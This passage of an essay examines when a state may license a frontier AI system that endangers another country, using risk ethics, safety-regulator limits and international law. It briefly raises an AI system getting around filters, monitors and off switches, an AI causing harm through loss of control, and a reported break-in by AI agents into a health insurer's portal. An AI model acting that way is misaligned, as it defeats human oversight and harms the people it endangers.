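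Driving is the simplest case. You may expose me to the risk of your driving because I may expose you to the risk of mine, and we are both better off than we would be without cars. The risks and benefits exchanged can also differ, as when someone who never drives gets food from shops that lorries supply. In both cases the person exposed to the risk also benefits, so large benefits to other people are not enough to justify imposing it.

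As described so far, Norland's licence fails this test because it gives Merrow nothing. That would change if the AI system designed medicines that Norland supplied to Merrow, and these reduced each person's yearly chance of death by three in ten thousand. The licence adds one in ten thousand, so each person would be safer overall and the arrangement would work to everyone's advantage. It might still be inequitable, for instance if Norland could make the system much safer for very little money and chose not to.

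Letting Merrow license an equally dangerous system of its own would make the exchange reciprocal, but both peoples could end up worse off. Hansson's condition rules this out because it requires the system of exchange to benefit the people exposed as well as treat them alike.

The condition is less clear about what counts as part of the "system". Norland might say that Merrow already gains from its trade, science and aid, and that the licence is one item in a long relationship that benefits both. The more Norland can include, the easier it is to find a net benefit for Merrow. This is less worrying inside one country, where the same institutions usually distribute the risks and the benefits and can correct an unfair result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an equitable system may need ways to remove or compensate for the social inequalities that disease and disability cause.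 Many states have something like this for their own citizens, but Norland and Merrow have no such arrangement between them. It would therefore be safer to count only benefits that depend on the licence, because otherwise Norland could use past generosity to justify any new danger.

### Losing safe options

Hansson assumes that exposing people to risk needs an excuse, which leaves the question of what is bad about exposure if the harm never comes. The American legal philosopher John Oberdiek tries to answer this in *Imposing Risk* (2017), starting from the fact that risk is more pervasive in modern life than it was for our ancestors. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, he thinks some of this risk is wrong because people have an interest in having enough safe options to choose between. He takes this from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a person can shape her own life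 only if she has an adequate range of options.

If someone hides traps in a field you often cross, you have fewer safe ways across it than you think, even if you never step on a trap or hear about them. Oberdiek says that a risk can affect a person's "normative life" in this way, even if it leaves her experience and health untouched. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, found this step inadequate, understandably. The traps make some paths dangerous, but a small chance of harm may leave every path open, and in nearly all years everyone in Merrow can do whatever they had planned. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* goes further and argues that risks in Oberdiek's sense, which depend on the available evidence, do not harm people at all.

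The comparison also fits Merrow's case poorly because nobody there can avoid the danger. Whatever a woman in Merrow does next year, she faces the same one in ten thousand risk. If that risk is enough to make an option unsafe, Norland has left her with no safe options, and if it isn't, she has lost none. Oberdiek's account explains well why losing safe options would be serious, but we still need to know how large a risk makes an option unsafe.

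His other main idea is more useful here. According to Jotwell, Oberdiek thinks that people who impose risks have a moral duty to describe them in a way they can justify to others. The size of a risk depends heavily on how someone describes it. Norland's company could describe the licence as permission to release a software product, and software products hardly ever kill anyone, or as permission to run a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. Oberdiek relies on the evidence that a reasonable person would use, so Norland could not escape blame by sincerely believing the more comfortable description.

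### Ten million separate dangers or one shared danger

Justifying a risk to each person is central to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Scanlon holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare her complaint against it with each other person's complaint against the alternatives, without adding the complaints together. A very large number of people's headaches therefore cannot outweigh one person's death.

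Contractualists disagree about how to treat a person's complaint against a policy when nobody yet knows whom it will harm. On the *ex ante* view, which Rüger describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, the strength of her complaint depends on what she can expect from the policy in advance. A slight chance of death gives her a slight complaint, which a modest benefit might outweigh. On the *ex post* view, complaints depend on how the policy turns out, so someone who dies has a complaint about her death.

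Suppose a new motorway saves everyone in a city ten minutes a day and kills about five people a year. The first form may allow it because, in advance, each resident might think a tiny chance of death worth the time saved. The second seems to forbid it because, afterwards, five people have died so that others could get to work sooner, and nobody would have lost nearly as much if the city had not built the road.

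Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the best-known defence of the before-the-event form. It discusses large, one-off risks such as a mass vaccination. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Frick breaks the vaccination down into individual gambles with the same risk for each person. If each gamble is acceptable to the person who faces it, the whole programme can be acceptable too, even though someone will almost certainly be harmed.

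To see what this means for Merrow, make the catastrophe worse. Suppose there is still a one in a thousand chance of it each year, but it would now kill all ten million people in Merrow instead of one million. Each person's yearly chance of death rises to one in a thousand, and the expected toll rises to 10,000. Compare this with a different licence, under which the AI system causes ten million unconnected dangers, perhaps through faulty medical advice, and each person separately has a one in a thousand chance of dying. (These numbers are again stipulations.)

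| | Ten million separate dangers | One shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's yearly chance of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies in a year | Practically zero | 999 in 1,000 |
| Deaths in a year | Almost always 9,700 to 10,300 | None, or all 10 million |

The range in the last row follows from the standard deviation. This is about 100 deaths when the dangers are independent, so the toll will nearly always be within 300 of the average. A toll near 10,000 is impossible when the danger is shared.

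Before the event, each person faces a one in a thousand chance of death under either licence, so her complaint is equally strong in both cases, and anything that would outweigh it in one would outweigh it in the other. Her prospects differ only if she also cares about other things, such as her children or her country outliving her. The shared danger is then worse for her, because if she died, everyone she hoped would survive her would die too.

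The separate dangers look much worse after the event than before it. Norland knows that roughly 10,000 people will die, though not which ones, and each of them will have a complaint about their own death. Jobs and cheaper services cannot outweigh that complaint for anyone. Only a benefit of similar size could, such as medicines that save people who would otherwise die.

The shared danger is harder to judge in this way, because in most years there are no victims. If a contractualist ignored how unlikely the catastrophe is and considered only what it would do to people, she would have to forbid the licence, but also aeroplanes, since any flight might crash into somebody's house. Holm, in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, defends the after-the-event form as a viable option but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that people find permissible. A contractualist could avoid this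 by discounting the victims' complaint by the chance that there will be any victims. That chance is practically one with separate dangers, so the complaint keeps its full weight, but it is one in a thousand with the shared danger, so the complaint is heavily discounted.

Oddly, this makes the licence that might wipe out Merrow much easier to justify than the one that will kill one person in a thousand. There is some reason to accept this, since Norland will very probably kill nobody under the first licence and can be almost sure of killing people under the second. But because everyone in Merrow shares the danger under the first licence, only that licence could leave no survivors to complain.

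With the discount, the two forms of the test also agree when a danger would kill everyone, because the chance that somebody dies then equals each person's chance of dying, one in a thousand. They differ for Norland's original licence, where the catastrophe kills one person in ten. Each person's complaint before the event is worth a ten-thousandth of a death, while a victim's discounted complaint afterwards is worth a thousandth. So the choice between the two forms matters a great deal for scattered harms and much less for a catastrophe that would kill nearly everyone.

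Neither form takes account of how many people would die. If Merrow had only one inhabitant, with a one in a thousand chance of death, his complaint would be as strong as that of anyone among ten million. Counting expected deaths does take account of the numbers, but it gives 10,000 for both licences. We could call the shared danger worse only by giving extra weight to large disasters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a common form of caution. Many people would rather accept a one in a thousand chance that one person dies than a one in 100,000 chance that fifty do, although the second has only half the expected deaths. Someone who maximises expected welfare and counts every death equally cannot share that preference.

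### What the two forms get wrong

In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds both forms problematic. One of his objections to judging before the event is that it makes it matter morally whether anyone knows who the victim will be. Suppose Norland knows that a test of its system will kill exactly one person in Merrow. Before anyone knows who, each person has a one in ten million chance of death and hardly any complaint. If an official then works out the victim's name, that person has an overwhelming complaint and the test must stop. Yet the test would kill one person whether or not the official found the name.

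Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a repair that discounts complaints by objective risk instead of the risk people estimate from their limited knowledge. This may help if the victim's fate depends on something already fixed, such as her genes. But it could make Norland's duties very hard to apply. The AI system may or may not already contain a dangerous flaw, so the objective chance of disaster could be much higher or lower than the one in a thousand that Norland's experts estimate. Norland can act only on the evidence it has, but given that evidence, it should look for the flaw.

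Suikkanen's own proposal is to judge by results, counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This fits Merrow's complaint better than either of the simpler forms, because Merrow's people object both to the catastrophe and to spending every year exposed to it. On his view, the second complaint is real even if the catastrophe never comes, although it is weaker than a complaint about death.

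*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the before-the-event form also cannot explain why victims of a risky but beneficial practice should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. If the practice was a good bet for everyone beforehand, nobody had a sufficient complaint, and the victim was simply unlucky. The protection view promises compensation, so its supporters cannot judge everything from the position before the event. Something like Suikkanen's combination would suit them better.

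### What a safety regulator tolerates

None of these accounts provides a number, but regulators have had to choose one. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. It sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are put at risk in society's wider interest. HSE generally regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as insignificant. These figures still stood in June 2025, when HSE announced that it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

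Norland's original licence exposes each person in Merrow to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is exactly the public limit. In the version where a catastrophe would kill everyone, the risk is ten times as high and reaches the limit for workers, who are at least paid. To lower each person's risk under the original licence to 1 in a million, Norland would have to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

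Being just inside the limit would not make the licence acceptable. HSE tolerates a risk of that size only if someone has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. It also says that the limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from the domestic use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE usually advises against significant new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million. The original licence would expose people in Merrow to ten times that risk.

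HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. Norland's catastrophe has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, five times the limit, and would kill at least a million. So the original licence just passes the individual test but clearly fails this one. The individual figure doesn't reveal the danger because it leaves out how many people would die at once.

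This comparison supports only limited conclusions. HSE derived the criterion for large accidents from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam, and it may suit an AI system even less. The individual limit also assumes that the risk serves the wider interest of a society to which the exposed person belongs. People in Merrow are not part of Norland's society, so Norland would have to show that the licence serves them too before it could rely on that limit. It would still be an open question whether Norland should choose the limit at all.

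### Five conditions for the host state

Some philosophers and computer scientists have begun to apply contractualism to AI, but they have asked something different. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes the theory as a guide to how AI systems themselves should behave. That does not tell us when a state may expose foreigners to such a system. The accounts above were made for traffic, vaccines and factories, and anyone who applies them to Norland has to extend them. They overlap enough to suggest five conditions. Norland could justify the licence to Merrow's people only if:

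1. it could not get benefits of similar importance in a way that endangered Merrow less (necessity);
2. it assessed the danger on the best available evidence, reduced it as far as it reasonably could and kept checking it (precaution);
3. each exposed person could expect to gain from the arrangement, and the arrangement shared out risks and benefits fairly (fair benefit);
4. it told Merrow how large it believed the danger was and why it accepted it (disclosed reasons);
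5. it arranged in advance to pay for the harm that the system might do (compensation).

The first condition requires Norland to consider alternatives before safeguards. Safety engineers distinguish between removing a hazard, such as by replacing a flammable chemical with one that does not burn, and guarding against it, such as by installing fire extinguishers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says engineers prefer to remove the hazard, because as long as it exists, an unexpected event can set it off. In Norland's case, the company might train a system that lacks information about making viruses, instead of one that has this information and is instructed to refuse questions. If the safer system would cure nearly as many diseases, Norland cannot call the dangerous one necessary.

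When a hazard remains, several safeguards are better than one, but only if they fail independently. The same entry describes three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying the figures suggests a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but a single fire could destroy them together. Norland's company might make the same mistake with a filter, a monitoring program and an off switch. An AI system capable enough to get around one might get around the others for the same reason.

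Precaution also matters because nobody can measure the one in a thousand chance that the example stipulates. The precautionary principle, as treaties and European law define it, allows governments to act against a danger that scientists reasonably suspect but cannot yet prove. Norland could not treat the lack of a reliable estimate as permission to go ahead, and it could not compare the licence with HSE's limits until it had a defensible estimate.

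Norland's present plan fails most plainly on fair benefit. Hansson's test concerns the people exposed to the risk, so a general promise that AI will make the world richer would not fix the plan. Norland would need to show what people in Merrow will receive and how that compares with their risk. It would also have to consider people unlikely to receive anything, such as villagers who live a day's walk from the nearest clinic.

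The duty to disclose reasons follows from Oberdiek's point about descriptions. Merrow's people cannot tell whether Norland has described the risk fairly unless they can see the description and the evidence behind it. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that officials not only give people good information but also find out what worries them and why. A supporter of the protection view who thinks Norland owes Merrow a hearing could appeal to this practice, although the guidance is about how a government should treat its own public.

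Compensation should cover exposure as well as injury. Norland could give everyone in Merrow money or medicines each year, and keep a fund or insurance for damage that the system causes. The yearly payment matters more than it would for an ordinary hazard, because the system could kill everyone in Merrow and leave no one to claim from the fund.

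## What protection does international law give against risk from another country's AI?

Under international law's no-harm rule, a state must not let anyone use its territory to cause significant harm in another state. The rule binds governments even when a private company causes the harm, so Norland could not defend itself against a complaint from Merrow by saying that someone else owns the AI system. But the rule grew out of disputes about smoke and rivers that crossed borders, and no international court has yet applied it to AI.

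### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide across the border into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, the tribunal held that no country may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. A private company ran the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and set limits on the smelter's emissions.

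The award would be of limited help to Merrow because it requires clear and convincing evidence of injury. The tribunal could examine fields that were already damaged, but Merrow faces only a risk and would not have that evidence until a million people were dead.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) deal directly with risk. The Commission is a body of lawyers elected by the United Nations General Assembly to codify and develop international law. The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm in another country, whether or not the two countries share a border. This includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which the commentary describes as typical of "ultrahazardous" activities. Whether a risk qualifies depends on the combined effect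 of the probability and the size of the harm. If AI is the kind of activity the articles cover, a yearly chance of one in a thousand that a million people die in Merrow is surely enough. The articles would still apply if Norland underestimated the danger, because the test is what a properly informed observer would have recognised.

The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, notes that the General Assembly took note of them. The International Law Commission's record of the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. The articles matter mainly because courts treat the duty of prevention as customary law, which binds states through their general practice, without requiring a signature. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the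 UN's court for disputes between states, confirmed this for environmental harm in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

The ICJ applied this duty in *Pulp Mills* (2010), after Uruguay authorised two large mills on the river it shares with Argentina despite Argentina's objections. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause such damage across a border, though each state may decide what the assessment contains. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina before authorising the mills, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. It considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, and the one mill in operation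 stayed open. A similar judgment for Merrow would establish that Norland had acted unlawfully but would leave the AI system running.

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more demanding. The Court found that the duty of prevention covers the climate system as a whole, not only damage that one state does to its neighbour. It called for a stringent standard of care because the threat is so grave. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies, for instance when it licenses fossil fuel extraction. Even a state that has suffered no special injury may hold it responsible. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and judges take them seriously.

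Causation would be easier to prove in Merrow's case than in a climate case, because the danger to Merrow comes from one system under one licence, while emissions come from every country. But it would be much harder to prove that the danger exists. In a climate case, the ICJ could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main conclusions governments approve, to establish the danger and its causes. AI has nothing equivalent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no dependable yearly probability of a catastrophe.

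### What a careful government must do

The duty of prevention is a duty of due diligence. A state must take the measures that others can reasonably expect of it, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. Norland would therefore not have broken the rule if the catastrophe happened despite proper care, but it could break the rule by being careless, even in a year when nothing went wrong.

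Under the articles of the International Law Commission, Norland would have to assess the risk to other countries before it authorised the system, monitor the company, and, if necessary, end the authorisation if the company broke its terms. Any major change would need a new authorisation. The commentary's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity, so training a more capable model in the same data centre would probably qualify. The more dangerous the activity, the more care Norland would have to take. It would have to keep up with scientific developments, and it might have to act against serious or irreversible damage before the science was certain.

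Governments have long disagreed about whose standard of reasonable care should apply. During the American Civil War, Britain failed to stop the *Alabama*, a warship built in an English shipyard, from leaving to attack Union shipping. At the later arbitration, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. Norland therefore could not excuse weak safety rules by saying that its own citizens lived under them too. In 1986, after chemicals from the company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government similarly acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

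However, the host state keeps the final decision. Norland must notify and consult Merrow's government, but if the two cannot agree, Norland may go ahead as long as it takes Merrow's interests into account. According to the commentary, any other rule would give Merrow a veto.

The two governments should aim for an equitable balance of interests, and some of the factors that the articles list resemble the ethical conditions on Norland's licence. For example, the governments should ask whether Norland could replace the activity with an alternative. But they should also weigh the activity's advantages for the host state against the potential harm to the other state. The articles therefore count benefits that only Norland receives in its favour, although on Hansson's principle of fair exchange such benefits could not justify a danger to Merrow. Another factor is how much the endangered state is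 prepared to pay towards prevention, so Norland could ask Merrow to help fund the safeguards that protect Merrow from destruction.

Norland may also withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must still provide as much as it can. The Commission calls this exception narrow, but it might be broad for frontier AI, because a company could claim that its test results, its security measures and the abilities of its unreleased models are all secret. A supporter of the protection view who wants Norland to disclose its reasons and ensure that each exposed person benefits is asking for more than the articles provide.

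### Does the rule cover software?

Norland might reply that none of this applies to a computer program. The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins exporters abroad. But the commentary sets a stricter test than that purpose requires. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality. For example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons store will explode because of what is in it, but not the chance that someone will fire the weapons in a war.

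Misuse of AI resembles the firing of the weapons. If a terrorist uses Norland's system to design a virus, the deaths are physical, but they result from the information he got from the system and what he then did. Loss of control is closer to the accidental explosion, since no person needs to decide to cause harm. But the system might do its damage by sending instructions to the computers that run power stations or hospitals, and a strict reader could deny that this is the right kind of physical link. For example, only data crossed the border when OpenAI's agents broke into the portal of Australia's health insurer.

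This strict reading fits the wording of the commentary better than its purpose. A system that shuts down hospitals is very different from an interest rate, and the deaths it caused would be as measurable as deaths from fumes. The Commission also declined to list the activities covered, partly because fast-changing technology would soon make a list out of date.

The customary rule may also cover more than the articles, which leave other customary duties in place. In *Corfu Channel* (1949) the ICJ held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That principle isn't limited to pollution, but it does require knowledge, and governments disagree about whether it binds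 them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with information technology, but only as a voluntary norm. Merrow's lawyers would thus have a good argument about loss of control and a weaker one about misuse, but no precedent for either.

### Do exposed people have rights of their own?

States owe the duties under the no-harm rule to other states, so if Merrow's government prefers a trade agreement with Norland to a lawsuit, its citizens cannot bring the claim themselves. Human rights treaties give individuals their own rights against the state. But these treaties usually protect only people within a state's "jurisdiction", and courts disagree about whether that can include people abroad who are endangered by an activity in the state.

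In its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided that a state's human rights obligations can extend to people outside its territory. Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might harm the Caribbean Sea and the people who depend on it. The Court reasoned that the state where an activity takes place controls that activity and is in a position to prevent the harm. People abroad therefore come under that state's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between the activity and a violation of their rights. The state must control the activity, but it does not need to control the victims or the place where they live.

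In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to follow this approach in *Duarte Agostinho*. Six young people from Portugal complained that their own country and 32 others had exposed them to heatwaves and wildfires by doing too little about emissions. The Court accepted that states control the activities on their territory that produce emissions, and that these emissions affect people elsewhere. But it held that a state normally has jurisdiction over someone abroad only if it controls the area or the person, and that control over the person's interests is not enough. If it were, states would owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world and could not foresee how far those duties went. The Court rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

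On the same day, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court ruled for an association of older Swiss women, which had complained that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. So a government's failure to cut emissions can violate the rights of people at home but give people abroad no claim. If the Court treated AI the same way, Norland's citizens might be able to challenge the licence as a danger to their lives, but people in Merrow could not.

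The Inter-American Court's reasoning suits Norland's case well, because one government can prevent the danger by refusing or withdrawing one licence. Part of the European objection is also weaker for AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so the applicants' approach would have made every European state owe duties to people everywhere for countless activities. Only a few countries host frontier AI developers, and their governments can identify the activities in question. But a system that could kill people anywhere would still give its host state duties to people everywhere, so a judge worried about how many people a state would owe duties to would have the same worry about AI.

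### The argument for a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, because versions of it appear in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety as well as the environment. They also argue that it can require governments to act, as well as justify action they choose to take. In 2011, for example, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that due diligence includes precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

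The rest of the argument concerns the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. European judges have required governments to license and supervise dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. States must protect life from private companies as well as from their own officials. Druzin and colleagues conclude that governments must keep assessing the dangers of AI, regulate the companies that develop it, and provide remedies. They rely mainly on OC-23/17 to extend these duties to people abroad.

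Their claim about precaution is contestable, as they acknowledge in their footnotes. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law, and some scholars limit it to the environment. But the conclusion may hold without this claim, because the 2001 articles already cover a low probability of disaster and make precaution part of due diligence. If the no-harm rule applies to AI, a duty to regulate follows directly from it.

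The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker forms. The strongest would make Norland's company prove that its system was safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical, because developers have most of the relevant information, but they admit that the idea lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. The weakest form only justifies restrictions that a state wants to impose. That might help Merrow defend a ban on Norland's products under trade law, but a ban would not stop a virus or a system that runs in Norland.

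The right to life gives less support than the argument suggests. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that the Human Rights Committee will consider threats that are not imminent. In that case, Torres Strait Islanders complained that rising seas might make their islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee found that Australia had violated some of their other rights, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time for protective measures. Norland could likewise argue that there is still time to protect against a catastrophe that will probably not happen for decades.

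The argument is weakest when it moves from residents to foreigners. The islanders lived in Australia, and the people near the waste site and the reservoir lived in the states they sued. Druzin and colleagues say the principle in OC-23/17 clearly covers threats from AI, but they do not discuss *Duarte Agostinho*, which had rejected that principle for Europe the year before. The Human Rights Committee offers better support. In General Comment 36, an official interpretation of the right to life, it tells states to regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people abroad. But general comments do not bind states, and the impact may not be "direct" if a terrorist's decision comes between the company and its victims.

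If we accept the whole argument, Norland must examine the danger and supervise the company. We do not know how much risk Norland may allow, because Druzin and colleagues deliberately do not specify what form regulation should take.

### Paying for harm across a border

If prevention failed, survivors in Merrow would want compensation. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that national liability rules are badly suited to providing it. A claimant often has to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused her injury. This is difficult when nobody can fully explain what an AI system did and several companies were involved. When the harm crosses a border, there are also disputes about which court may hear the case and whose law applies. Suppose a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false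 information. The local firm may well be liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company is too.

Tran looks for solutions in fields that have faced similar problems. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, even in countries with weak courts. Nuclear treaties make a reactor's operator solely liable, regardless of fault, and send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris Convention of 1960, in its present form, also requires at least €700 million to be available from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

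Tran doubts that channelling would work for AI. A nuclear plant has one operator with a lot of capital, but an AI product may combine the work of many firms, some of them small, whose contributions are hard to trace. This argument is persuasive for the chatbot but less so for Norland's licence, under which a single company builds and runs the system. Channelling exists so that victims don't have to work out who contributed what, and a treaty could name the developer of any model above a certain level of capability as the liable party. Openly released models would be more difficult because thousands of people might alter them after release, though the developer still chose to release the model knowing that it could not take it back.

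The amount of compensation is a greater problem. The three layers of the Paris Convention total €1.5 billion, or €1,500 for each of a million deaths in Merrow, with nothing left for the injured. Tran accepts that only governments could cover losses much larger than private insurers can bear, but points out that the public would then pay for the disasters while companies kept the profits. Merrow's public would have particularly strong grounds to object to paying.

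States would also have to agree on such a scheme, and Tran is pessimistic about this while the United States and China are competing over AI. Even for nuclear power, the Paris Convention and its UN counterpart, the Vienna Convention, operated separately until the late 1980s, and China has joined neither. A liability treaty would do little for the people endangered by the main host states if those states did not join it.

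### What binds developers at the end of 2026

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act's main provisions do not directly address the risk of extinction, as Druzin and colleagues complain, but its preamble mentions problems of human control among the systemic risks.

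These rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, but they exist for Europe's benefit. Companies must assess risks "at Union level". People in Merrow will also be safer if a company builds its safeguards for European customers into every copy of a model, but they have no complaint under the Act if it doesn't. The rules may not apply at all to a company that uses a model only internally, which matters because several of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

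In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from the states. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care and to be able to shut their models down. In 2025, the state adopted a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the victims need not be Californians. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

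People abroad may benefit from such laws without having any right to have them enforced. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the 2025 Act. In November he sued OpenAI under a different law. Australians might be safer if he wins, but he could settle or drop the suit without consulting them.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

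These American measures fall short of the 2001 articles, which require a country to authorise a hazardous activity before it begins. The state laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents, and the accord relies on promises. If the no-harm rule covers frontier AI, the United States could not defend this approach by saying that it protects Americans no better than foreigners, because Britain's similar argument about the *Alabama* failed.

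### Having a right and finding a court

Even if Merrow's lawyers are right on every point, they need somewhere to bring the case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. Merrow would need the host state's agreement or a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over this kind of dispute. It could instead do what Vanuatu did on climate change and persuade the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, which would not bind the host. Under the International Law Commission's articles, either government could insist on an impartial fact-finding commission if the two failed to agree on another procedure within six months. Both would have to consider the commission's findings in good faith but would not have to follow them.

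Individuals have even fewer options. The United States has not joined the American Convention on Human Rights, which the Inter-American Court interpreted in OC-23/17. It has ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights but does not let individuals bring complaints against it to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed that treaty but not ratified it. The European Court has authority over Britain and France, where Google DeepMind and Mistral have their headquarters, but *Duarte Agostinho* would be an obstacle for a claimant from Merrow.

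That leaves the courts of the host state. The 2001 articles say that if a state lets people seek protection or compensation, it may not turn away exposed foreigners because of their nationality, their residence or the place where the injury might occur. A 1974 convention between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden makes this a treaty right for environmental harm. A Dane whom a Swedish factory might harm can ask a Swedish court or authority whether the factory should be operating at all, on the same terms as a Swede. She can do this without having a vote in Sweden, before she becomes ill, and without the Danish government taking up her case.

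A similar treaty between Norland and Merrow would give people in Merrow a way to challenge the licence before the catastrophe. But it would entitle them only to the same treatment as Norlanders. If Norland's law let nobody challenge an AI licence, its courts could turn away people from Merrow without discriminating against them.

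## Can protection be adequate when the harm could be irreversible?

If a lorry from Norland knocks down a wall in Merrow, the wall's owner can rebuild it and send Norland the bill. Protection often works this way. People take reasonable care, and when accidents still happen, whoever caused them pays. But if a catastrophe kills most of a country, the loss can't be repaired, and there may be nobody left to claim compensation.

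### Paying afterwards

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argues that everyone a decision might affect, including foreigners, should ideally take part in it. A summary on the blog Knowledge Should Be Free (2021) quotes him as admitting that this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since nobody could organise that, he proposes that states instead agree on a body of international law under which outsiders receive compensation when another state's decisions damage their interests.

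The summary gives Goodin's example of a fishing quota, which binds only a country's own fishermen but affects everyone who fishes in the same waters. Suppose Norland raises its quota and Merrow's boats catch less. Compensation suits this case well because Merrow's fishermen have lost money, which Norland can repay, and they are still there to receive it. Knowing that it will have to pay also gives Norland a reason to consider them before it sets the quota, which is much of what a vote would have achieved.

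In the version of the AI licence under which a catastrophe would kill all ten million people in Merrow, compensation of $1 million for each death would total $10 trillion. That rate is modest, since American transport regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they decide which safety improvements are worth their cost.

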